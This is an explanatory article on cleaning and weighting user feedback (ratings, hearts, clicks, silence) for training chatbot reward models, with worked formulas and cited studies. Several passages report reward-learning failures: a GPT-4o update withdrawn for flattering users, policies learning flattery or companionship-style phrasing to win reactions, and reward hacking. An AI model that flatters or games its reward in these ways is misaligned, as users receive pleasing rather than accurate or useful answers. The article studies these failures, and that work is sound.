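# Preprocessing and weighting user feedback for reward model training

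## User feedback and how a reward model learns from it

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with human judgements of its answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first use the judgements to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. They then train the chatbot to write responses that earn high numbers. Paid annotators supplied the judgements when the method was new, but some companies with popular products now train reward models on records of what their own users do. The raw records are unreliable until someone has prepared them, because users see different things, most never give feedback, they read a five-star scale in different ways, and a few try to mislead.

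A user signal is recorded behaviour that somebody treats as evidence about a chatbot's response. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a jumper and receives four paragraphs of advice. She may press the thumbs-up button or tap a heart, correct the chatbot by typing "no, it's wool, not cotton", press the button that generates a new answer, or copy one paragraph and send it to her sister. Most often she will do none of these, and the company's log will show no activity after the reply. This silence is also a signal, but it is the hardest to interpret because she may have been satisfied and gone to wash the jumper, or she may have given up on the chatbot.

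### Kinds of signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user deliberately gives, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written comment. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which somebody else infers a judgement. Meta used both when it trained models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists heart, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written comments, and one implicit signal, which is whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds clicks, copies and skips. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions other possible signals, such as the tone of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the next day. Han and colleagues call a heart reaction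 implicit, but it is explicit by the definition above, because a user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it is scarce. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI assistant receive a heart. Implicit feedback appears in nearly every log, but its meaning has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that people often read a useful answer without copying it, and a user who keeps typing may be enjoying the conversation or still waiting for a correct answer. Typed corrections fall between the two kinds. The user means to object, but somebody has to find the objection in the text, as *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did when drawing 186,000 training examples from a collection of real chats.

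Unlike users, annotators are paid, follow written instructions, and mostly judge answers to questions that other people asked. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. A thumbs-up gives only a pointwise label, which rates a single response without comparing it to another. Annotators tend to produce pairs and users tend to produce pointwise labels, but either group can produce both. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown users two answers and asked them to choose one. Lambert includes his own screenshot of such a choice in *Preference Data*,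 a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

Companies want user feedback partly because annotation is slow and expensive. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 small, with data delivered over about six weeks and much of the early batches discarded. User feedback accumulates as a by-product of running the service. It also concerns the currently deployed model, which matters because preference data works best when the responses come from a model closely related to the one being trained.

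The other reason is that annotators' preferences may differ from users'. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, which may miss the goals of everyday users. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already noted that their contractors could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer, might misjudge what the customer meant, and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Still, a user's reaction is evidence of what that user liked at that moment rather than a careful judgement of quality. Meta found that training on heart reactions increased the number of hearts, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update trained in part on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it flattered people. Nie and colleagues at Meta kept annotators' preferences as the main reward because their user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas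 they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' pairs.

### How a reward model turns judgements into scores

A reward model is usually built from a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. At first, this number is meaningless. In each training step, the model scores a response from the records, a formula called the loss measures how badly the score fits the human judgement, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

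For preference pairs the usual loss comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his RLHF course, writes each strength as e raised to a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the winner's strength then leaves

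P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns that into a quantity to minimise:

loss for a pair = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the human's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the human had chosen the lower-scored response instead, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the gradient for each score equals one minus the predicted probability, so it is 2.7 times as large when the model gets the pair wrong.

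The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning. The labels are relative too. The chosen response was better than the alternative shown, but both may have been wrong.

Pointwise labels need another formula, since there is no second score to subtract. Developers write the label s as 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it did not, and use the cross-entropy loss:

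loss for a single response = −[s × log σ(r) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(r))].

A response that scores 1.0 has a 0.73 predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The loss is 0.31 if the user pressed thumbs-up and 1.31 if not, the same figures as before. The pairwise loss and the cross-entropy loss use the same formula, because a preference pair is a cross-entropy record whose score is the difference between the two responses' scores and whose label is always 1.

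In the pointwise case, however, the level of the score matters, because σ(r) estimates how often the signal occurs. If a model is trained on all of an assistant's messages and one in a thousand received a heart, it could achieve a fairly low loss by scoring every message −6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001. The loss trains the model to predict hearts, whether or not a likely heart indicates a good answer.

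### The general weighted loss

Both formulas fit into a single expression that also has room for everything a developer might do to the records beforehand:

total loss = sum over records i of w(i) × loss(model score for record i, T(signal i)).

The rule T turns a raw signal into a label. It may map a thumbs-up to 1, or four stars out of five to 0.75, since cross-entropy accepts labels between 0 and 1. The weight w(i) sets how much record i counts. The table works through five invented records.

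| Raw signal | Label T | Weight w | Model score | Loss | w × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Thumbs-down | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| Four stars out of five | 0.75 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| User copied the reply | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Thumbs-down from a suspected bot | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.127 | 0 |

The total is 2.536. If the developer had given the suspected bot a weight of 1, the total would have been 4.663, with nearly half of it coming from one hostile click.

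Each way of preparing feedback changes T, w or both. Normalisation rescales signals to make values from different users, tasks or formats comparable. It changes T when a developer measures each rating against that user's average, and w when the developer divides each user's weight by the number of records the user left. Clipping replaces any rating or weight beyond a chosen limit with that limit. Weighting usually means setting w by the kind of signal, so a thumbs-down might count twice as much as a copy. Discounting lowers w for sources that seem unreliable. Discarding a record sets its w to zero, and relabelling one changes its T.

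Silence shows why it helps to keep T and w separate. Developers who say they "ignore" users who do not react may be setting w = 0, which treats silence as no evidence, or setting T(silence) = 0 with full weight, which adds a negative label to the training set for every unanswered reply.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles the total loss without changing which model minimizes it. Leaving the data alone still weights it. With w = 1 throughout, a user who reacts 300 times counts as much as 300 users who react once. Limiting how much data each source can supply also acts as a weighting. Nie and colleagues let no single AI character supply more than 3% of the conversations they kept, which gave the surplus from a popular character a weight of zero. The InstructGPT loss contains an explicit weight. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking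 nine yields 36, so Ouyang and colleagues divide by the number of pairs to keep a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

### From scores to a policy, and some confusing names

Once the reward model is finished, developers use its scores to train the chatbot, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, commonly the policy as it stood before this stage:

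objective = average of [ r(prompt, response) − β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference model's probability) ].

If a response scores 2.0 and is 20 times as probable as under the reference model, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, about 0.30, and a net reward of 1.70.

Rejection sampling is a simpler method that needs no reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune on the best. Nie and colleagues built several models of user signals but used only two to help choose these responses, one predicting whether the user would continue and the other whether the user would leave a thumbs-up. They describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

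Two ways of rescaling a finished reward model's scores have names that could be mistaken for data preparation. Ouyang and colleagues "normalize" their scores by adding a constant, chosen so that responses written by their contractors average zero. They can choose any constant because adding one doesn't change the pairwise loss. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the result through the sigmoid. If the reference scores 1, responses that scored 3 and 6 come out at 0.88 and 0.99, so the policy has little to gain from pursuing extreme scores. Either operation can steady training, but unlike preparing the feedback, neither can change which of two responses to a prompt ranks higher. If the reward model has learned from hostile votes to score a false answer above a true one, the false answer will still rank higher after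 rescaling.

The other is ratio clipping, part of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) divide the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and give no credit for moving that ratio outside a band around 1, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. For a chatbot, an action is typically the choice of the next word or part of a word. If a well-rewarded word rises from a probability of 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, but the algorithm credits the policy as though it were 1.2. GRPO, a related algorithm that Nie and colleagues used, clips the ratio in the same way. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update but does not change the feedback or the scores, so if the reward model overrates flattery, the policy will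 still learn to flatter, in smaller steps.

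## Correcting for what users saw and whether they responded

Gaps in user feedback logs are not evenly distributed. Exposure bias occurs when feedback is missing because users never saw what they would have judged. People can click only the search results they notice, and someone who stops reading a chatbot's answer after two paragraphs will not object to a mistake in the fourth. Response bias occurs when users see a response and have an opinion about it but do not record it. Few users press any feedback button, and those who do are not a random sample of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Collecting more data of the same kind corrects neither bias, because the new records have gaps in the same places.

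Researchers developed the standard correction for exposure bias while studying search engines, where a result's position on the page largely determines whether anyone looks at it.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from what a click requires. The user has to examine the result and then judge it relevant. If the chance of examining it depends only on its position, then

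P(click) = P(user examines that position) × P(user judges the result relevant).

The propensity, p, is the probability that a user examines a result. The developer wants to know whether the user would find the result relevant, but the log contains only clicks. To correct for this, the developer can count each click as 1/p instead of 1, and everything else as zero. A relevant result then contributes 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages to p × 1/p = 1. An irrelevant result contributes nothing. On average, the weighted clicks therefore equal the number of clicks there would have been if users had examined every result.

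Suppose a search engine shows results A and B 1,000 times each. Users always see A, at the top of the page, and click it 100 times. They see B a quarter of the time and click it 40 times. To correct for this difference, we divide each result's clicks by the probability that users saw it. Each click on B then counts as 1/0.25 = 4, so B's 40 clicks become 160, while A's stay at 100. Among users who saw each result, 10% clicked A and 16% clicked B.

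In the general weighted loss, this means setting w to 1/p for every click. Weighting clicks was enough for Joachims and colleagues, because their loss counts how many other results a new ranking would place above the clicked one and so doesn't require records of rejection. The method works only if every relevant result has some chance of being examined, because no weight can recover users' opinions of results they never see. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, accidental clicks do not change which ranking comes out best, as long as people who examine a relevant result are more likely to click it than people who examine an irrelevant one.

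The developer still has to estimate the propensities. Click rates by position are a poor guide because a good search engine puts its best results at the top, so the top position gets more clicks partly because its results are more relevant. Joachims and colleagues separated the effect of position from that of relevance by having the engine swap the result it ranked first with one at a randomly chosen position before showing the page. The same result then appears sometimes in first place and sometimes in, say, fifth. Since its relevance has not changed, any difference in its click rate comes from the position. If users click the results the engine ranked first 20% of the time when shown first and 5% of the time when shown fifth, they examine fifth place a quarter as often as first. This ratio is enough to set the weights, because only their relative sizes matter.

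They tested the method on a working search engine for scientific papers, arXiv's full-text search according to a summary under the same title (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2018). A week of swaps across the first 21 positions gave propensities that fell to about 0.12. They then trained a ranker on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days and compared it with two other rankers by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one page and counts whose results the user clicks. The weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This second comparison isolates the effect of the weighting, and a result so lopsided would arise by chance about six times in a thousand, though it covers only 257 queries on one specialised search engine.

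### What the weights cost

Weighting removes bias but adds noise. B's 40 clicks would vary by about 6 from one batch of 1,000 to the next, and since each counts as 4, the corrected figure is 160 give or take 25. A's is 100 give or take 10. If users saw B only 1% of the time, it would get an average of 1.6 clicks per batch, each counting as 100. The corrected figure would always be a multiple of 100, and in about one batch in five it would be 0. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in recommendation, where a few records with tiny propensities can dominate the estimate.

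Joachims and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated clicks on search results that experts had rated for Yahoo. The unweighted ranker hardly improved as they added clicks, because its errors came from bias. The weighted ranker kept improving until it approached one trained directly on the expert ratings. But on small datasets the unweighted ranker did better, and capping the weights closed only part of the gap.

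Wrong propensities are a separate danger. B outranks A only if users see B less than 40% of the time. A developer who guessed 50% would credit B with 80 clicks and still rank A first, while one who guessed 10% would credit B with 400. In the same simulations, overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot. This makes sense because an estimate that is too high only moves the weights back towards no correction, while one that is too low inflates the weight of a few clicks. Developers of recommender systems have often assumed that propensity follows a simple power law in an item's popularity, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still calls the choice of propensities a major challenge.

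Many companies avoid the swaps and learn relevance and propensity together from ordinary logs. They train one network to score the content and another to score the position, and fit the combination to the clicks. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) points out that this can fail if the search engine never moves documents between positions. If A always comes first and B always second, two explanations fit the example's clicks equally well: users see B a quarter of the time and 16% of those who see it like it, or they always see it and 4% like it. The paper's longer version offers a weighting scheme that reduces some of the distortion caused by the existing ranker, but to tell the two explanations apart, a developer needs logs in which the same document, or documents with similar features, appeared at different positions.

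In the largest public test of these corrections, four standard methods did no better overall than no correction. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, ran the test on more than 1.2 billion search sessions, which the company released along with expert ratings of nearly 400,000 results. They took their propensities from a software library. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) instead estimated propensities from the Baidu data, removed placeholder documents and tuned every method. The pointwise corrections they tested predicted clicks better but barely improved agreement with the experts. When they trained language models from scratch, inverse propensity weighting made the rankings worse. On a measure that rewards putting relevant documents near the top, where a random ordering scored about 6.69, the score fell from 7.25 to 6.30 with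 a pointwise loss and from 8.48 to 7.45 with a loss that compares all the results on a page.

The pointwise failure may be partly due to the formula. Cross-entropy needs labels for non-clicks as well as clicks, so the weight has to go into the label T. A click at a propensity of 0.25 gets a label of 4, and a non-click gets 0. These labels are correct on average, but the coefficient of the (1 − s) term for that click is now 1 − 4 = −3, so the loss for that record has no lower limit. A few noisy labels can then do a lot of damage.

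That would not explain the listwise result. Hager and colleagues rule out the simplest explanation, that Baidu's users had no position bias, since the bias was strong by all four methods of estimating it. They suggest instead that the existing ranker was already good, that the experts rated documents from much further down the list than users had seen, or that experts and users disagree about relevance. The last suggestion is plausible because an untuned word-matching formula agreed with the experts better than any of the smaller ranking models trained on clicks. Joachims and colleagues judged rankers by users' clicks, and the correction worked. The correction estimates what users would click if they saw everything, which may differ from what an expert would call relevant.

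### Reweighting a reward model's comparisons

A chatbot usually shows one answer, so there are no positions to swap. Exposure bias arises instead because people have judged only the responses that some earlier version of the model wrote, and the policy's responses become less like those as training continues.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a weighting problem. They multiply the loss for each preference pair by

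w = (new probability of chosen / old probability of chosen) × (new probability of rejected / old probability of rejected),

where "new" and "old" refer to the current policy and to the model that wrote the pair. A pair of the sort the current policy would write counts for more, and a pair it would never write counts for almost nothing. The old probability is a propensity, and here the developer can calculate it exactly from the old model instead of estimating it from swaps. Every so often during training, they refit the reward model with updated weights and carry on. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this produced better policies than ordinary PPO without any new labels.

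The weights are even less stable than in search. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if the new policy makes each of 100 words 5% more likely, the ratio for that response is about 131. If both responses in a pair changed this way, the pair would get a weight of about 17,000. As one remedy, Ackermann and colleagues describe raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 reduces 17,000 to about 2.7, but this lets some of the bias back in. The method also assumes a judgement for every pair, which paid annotators provide but users do not.

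### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Whether people rate something can depend on what they think of it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service where listeners could rate songs from one to five. Most rating-prediction methods assume that ratings are missing at random, which means that, given the ratings that are present, the chance of a rating being absent does not depend on what it would have been.

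In 2006 the researchers collected survey answers and ratings from 35,786 listeners. Among the 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings on record, about 65% thought their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Some 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, and 78% said so for songs they hated, but only 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers then asked each listener to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than among the ratings the same people had left in ordinary use of LaunchCast. In roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the gap did not arise because listeners had become harsher. Part of it was exposure bias, because LaunchCast let listeners steer what it played towards songs they liked.

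A developer could easily miss the problem, because the usual check is to test the model on held-out ratings, which have the same gaps as the training data. Marlin and colleagues could see it because they had also asked listeners to rate songs picked for them at random. When they trained on the ordinary ratings and tested on the random songs, adding even a simple model of why ratings go missing improved the predictions significantly.

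Suppose 1,000 people read a chatbot's answer and 800 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied press thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied press thumbs-down, the company receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, and an answer with 80% approval appears to have 44%. Weighting each thumbs-up by 50 and each thumbs-down by 10 would restore the true figures. But these response rates depend on the opinion itself, so swapping cannot reveal them. The company would have to ask a random sample of users for their opinion, as Marlin and colleagues did, and hope that most answered.

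### Silence as a label

Positive-only signals such as a heart or a copy are harder still, because a user who disliked the response and a user who liked it but did nothing leave the same record. The chance of a reaction is

P(reaction) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, if they like it).

Suppose people like 60% of replies in both companionship chats and coding chats, but are ten times likelier to show it in the first.

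| Kind of chat | Like the reply | React if they like it | Observed reactions | Score the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 60% | 0.5% | 0.30% | −5.81 |
| Coding | 60% | 0.05% | 0.03% | −8.11 |

The last column assumes that the developer labels silence 0 and trains with cross-entropy. The model has learned the reaction rates correctly, but a developer who reads the scores as satisfaction will conclude that people like companionship replies far more, when they like both kinds equally. About 60% of the zeros in the training data are labels for replies the user liked.

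Users' readiness to react depends on how the response is written as well as on the prompt. If it depended on the prompt alone, it would hardly matter, because reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt. For rare reactions, the score is close to log P(like) + log P(react if they like it), so a policy can raise it through either term. Of two equally useful answers to a coding question, the one that sounds more like a companionship chat will score higher. Han and colleagues at Meta, who labelled every reply without a heart as 0, found that hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often left them when closing a conversation on a warm note.

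Giving silence a weight of zero does not solve the problem. With a heart button, the only labels left would be 1s, and the model could minimise its loss by scoring every response as high as possible.

Wang and colleagues propose a fractional label instead. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to estimate the chance l that the user likes a response and one to estimate the chance a that a user acts on it. Each reaction gets the label 1. Each silence gets the probability that the user liked the response anyway:

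P(liked, given silence) = l × (1 − a) / (1 − l × a).

With l at 0.6, silence gets a label of 0.13 when users act 90% of the time, 0.43 when they act half the time and 0.60 when they act 0.5% of the time. Silence therefore changes the estimate less when users act less often. ImplicitRM recalculates the labels as the two networks improve.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets by hiding labels to imitate users not responding, then comparing each model's scores with the complete labels. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the scores account for.

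| Treatment of silence | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means "no" | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting, silence still "no" | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM without a learned chance of acting | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse propensity weighting barely helped on two datasets and hurt on the third, because reweighting leaves the false zeros in place. The full method also led to safer policies. A small chatbot trained with its PKU-SafeRLHF reward model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, compared with 0.84 when the reward model was trained by treating silence as "no".

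These results come from simulated users who reacted often. The lowest rate the researchers tried for acting on a liked response was 10%, whereas Meta saw hearts on about 0.1% of all messages. Wang and colleagues also prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities behind the labels are correct, but a log of reactions cannot establish that they are. For example, a reaction rate of 0.30% could mean that users liked 60% of responses and reacted to 0.5% of those, or that they liked 30% and reacted to 1% of those. Swapping resolves the same ambiguity in search. For missing reactions, the nearest equivalent is again to ask a random sample of users what they thought.

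### Resampling rare reactions

Hearts are also so rare that a model trained on ordinary messages from Meta's assistant would see only about 1,000 in a million messages, and nearly all of its training examples would have none. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts, raising the share from 0.1% to 10%.

The effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In real traffic the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training set they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Resampling has multiplied the odds by 999/9 = 111, which has the same effect, on average, as leaving the data alone and giving each heart 111 times the weight of a silence. To turn a predicted probability q back into a real one, divide its odds by 111:

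real probability = q / (q + 111 × (1 − q)).

A prediction of 50% means even odds, so the real odds are 1 to 111 and the real probability is about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to 0.1%. Resampling adds log 111, about 4.7, to the raw score of every response. A model that gave every message the same score would converge to −2.2 instead of −6.9.

The correction moves every score by the same amount, so it does not change the order of the responses. A developer can ignore it if they only want to pick the best of four candidates, or if they measure quality by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen message with a heart scores above a randomly chosen one without. Han and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85, and chose the measure partly because it does not depend on how common hearts are.

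The correction matters whenever someone uses the probability itself, for example to forecast how many hearts a new model will receive. Meta's baseline chatbot had an average predicted probability of 2.2% on a fixed set of prompts, while its real rate of hearts was about 0.1%. A developer forecasting hearts would have to convert each prediction before averaging, because the formula is nonlinear. The correction also matters when a developer adds the probability to other rewards. Predictions of 10% and 50% are 40 percentage points apart before conversion and 0.8 points apart after it, so the same weight on the heart reward would have about a fiftieth of the influence.

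Resampling corrects neither exposure bias nor response bias. Resampling the two kinds of chat above together would raise their reaction rates from 0.30% and 0.03% to about 25% and 3.2%, but the odds of a reaction would still differ by a factor of ten. Resampling each kind separately, so that hearts made up 10% of both, would close the gap. This is equivalent to normalising by task, and it would also erase any real difference in how much people liked the two.

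## Normalising ratings and clipping extreme values

Users apply rating scales differently. One person gives four stars to any answer that works, while another gives four stars only to the best answers. Signals also come in different units, such as single clicks for a thumbs-up and seconds for viewing time, which can run into the thousands. Normalisation corrects for these differences, and clipping limits how much any one value can affect training.

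### Rescaling each user's ratings

The simplest normalisation, mean-centring, subtracts the user's average. A z-score also divides by the user's standard deviation, which measures how widely that user's ratings spread. A quantile rank keeps only the order:

centred rating = rating − user's mean

z-score = (rating − user's mean) / user's standard deviation

quantile rank = (number of the user's ratings below this one + half the number equal to it, itself included) / number of the user's ratings

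The table applies all three to four invented users.

| User | All ratings | Rating to normalise | Centred | z-score | Quantile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | +1 | +1.22 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | +2 | +1.22 | 0.83 |
| Cara | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |

Mean-centring makes Ben's five stars count twice as much as Ana's, only because he uses more of the scale. Z-scores and quantile ranks treat the two ratings alike. Quantile ranks lie between 0 and 1, so they can be used directly as labels in the cross-entropy loss, whereas centred ratings and z-scores need a different loss, such as squared error.

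Cara gave every response the same score, so her standard deviation is zero and her z-score is undefined. Raters like her are common. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), paid workers rated single responses from 1 to 5 and rarely changed their score within a session. The researchers then asked them to compare each response with the one before it, and 70% of the answers favoured the current response, which is a different bias.

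Thumbs-up buttons have the same problem in a simpler form. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models each user as approving any item whose quality exceeds a personal threshold. After centring, a thumbs-up from someone who approves of 95% of what she rates becomes 0.05, and one from someone who approves of 10% becomes 0.9. The difference is reasonable because the stricter user's approval is better evidence of a good response.

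Normalising ratings by user matters mainly for pointwise labels. Preference pairs do not need it if the same person judged both responses. A generous rater who gives 5 and 4 stars and a harsh one who gives 3 and 2 both put the first response one star ahead.

### Shrinkage for users with few ratings

Dev's only rating was a one-star complaint, but all three formulas turn it into a neutral value or no value at all. They depend on a user's average reflecting that user's habits, and one rating is not enough to tell whether the user is harsh or the answer was bad.

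Shrinkage handles this by estimating how far each user departs from the global mean and pulling the estimate towards zero when there are few ratings:

user's offset = sum of (rating − global mean) / (penalty + number of the user's ratings)

normalised rating = rating − (global mean + user's offset)

Suppose the global mean is 4.0 and the penalty is 9. Dev's single one-star rating is 3 below the mean, so his offset is −3 / (9 + 1) = −0.3. His expected rating is therefore 3.7, and his one star becomes −2.7, close to the unadjusted −3. If he had left nine one-star ratings, his offset would be −1.5 and each rating would count as −1.5. With 91 of them, his offset would be −2.73 and each would count as only −0.27.

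In the simplest model, the best penalty is the variance of ratings around each user's own long-run mean, divided by the variance of those means across users. If the standard deviations are 0.9 and 0.3 stars respectively, the penalty is 0.81 / 0.09 = 9. The penalty should be smaller when users' long-run means differ more.

These formulas became well known through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how customers would rate films, which ended in 2009. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the winning entry. It starts from a "baseline predictor", the sum of the global mean, an offset for the film and an offset for the user. If the mean is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less than the average user, the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. In the simplest version, Koren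 used a penalty of 25 for films and 10 for users after testing different values on held-out ratings.

Koren subtracted both offsets because he wanted to isolate personal taste. Someone training a reward model usually wants to keep the item's offset, which measures how good people generally find it, and remove only the user's. Koren computed each user's offset after subtracting the film's, so that a customer who happened to watch bad films did not look harsh. This is harder with chatbots because most responses have only one reader. There is no item average to subtract, so a user who got bad answers looks the same as one who is hard to please.

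Users' rating habits also change. Koren found that the ratings a user gave on one day tended to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of mood or because another member of the household was using the account. He added an offset for each user on each day, and a factor for how strongly each user reacts to a film's general merit. Finally, he let the film's offset vary with the number of ratings the user gave that day. The table gives the typical error in stars (the root mean squared error) on ratings that Netflix had withheld.

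| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Offsets that change over time | 0.9605 |
| The same, with each user's own scale | 0.9555 |
| The same, with the number of ratings that day | 0.9278 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |

The third predictor beat Netflix's own system without using any information about which kinds of film a customer likes. Koren suspected that the count of ratings worked because people who rate many films at once are usually recalling films they saw long ago, and they remember to rate the ones they loved or hated. If so, part of what looked like a difference in rating scale was response bias.

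### Differences between tasks

Ratings also depend on what the user was doing. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, and that their reward models learned to predict labels from the task instead of from the quality of the response.

A model can score well overall by using that shortcut alone. Suppose a company has 1,000 thumbs from role-play chats, of which 90% are up, and 1,000 from image requests, of which 50% are up. A model that gives every role-play response a score of 2.2 and every image response a score of 0 predicts both rates correctly. Its AUROC, here the chance of ranking a thumbs-up above a thumbs-down, is 0.74 if ties count as half. Within each task, however, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because every response gets the same score. The company should therefore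 compute AUROC separately for each task. The AUROC of 0.85 that Han and colleagues reported for hearts covers all kinds of conversation, so some of it may come from recognising which kinds attract hearts.

A developer can remove the shortcut by reweighting. If each thumbs-down from role-play counts nine times, the two tasks have the same balance of labels. Alternatively, the developer can give each task its own constant during training,

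predicted log-odds of a thumbs-up = r(prompt, response) + c(task),

with c set to log 9, about 2.2, for role-play and to 0 for images. The score r then has to explain only why some responses do better than others in the same task, and the developer drops c when scoring new responses. Rare tasks need shrinkage for the same reason that Dev did.

Nie and colleagues met a related problem when choosing prompts for further training. They first looked for prompts whose responses had low average scores, but long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, and role-play and romantic prompts were over-represented fourfold. They switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. This avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change their variance.

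### When the difference is real

Normalising ratings by task assumes that differences between tasks come from users' rating habits. If the chatbot is worse at one task, normalising hides that difference in quality.

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined an assistant that guides people through practical tasks at home. Users gave it 4.01 stars on average for recipes and less for do-it-yourself (DIY) tasks. The averages alone don't show whether DIY users are stricter or the assistant is worse at DIY. Users who completed a task gave 4.17 stars, while those who never started one gave 3.05, so the ratings partly reflect whether the assistant was useful. If fewer DIY users finish their tasks, part of the gap is probably due to the assistant being worse at DIY.

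The company could also ask annotators to judge both kinds of task by one standard. But the three annotators who read the transcripts in this study agreed much better with each other (rank correlation 0.70) than with the users (0.24). They may have consistently judged something other than what the users cared about.

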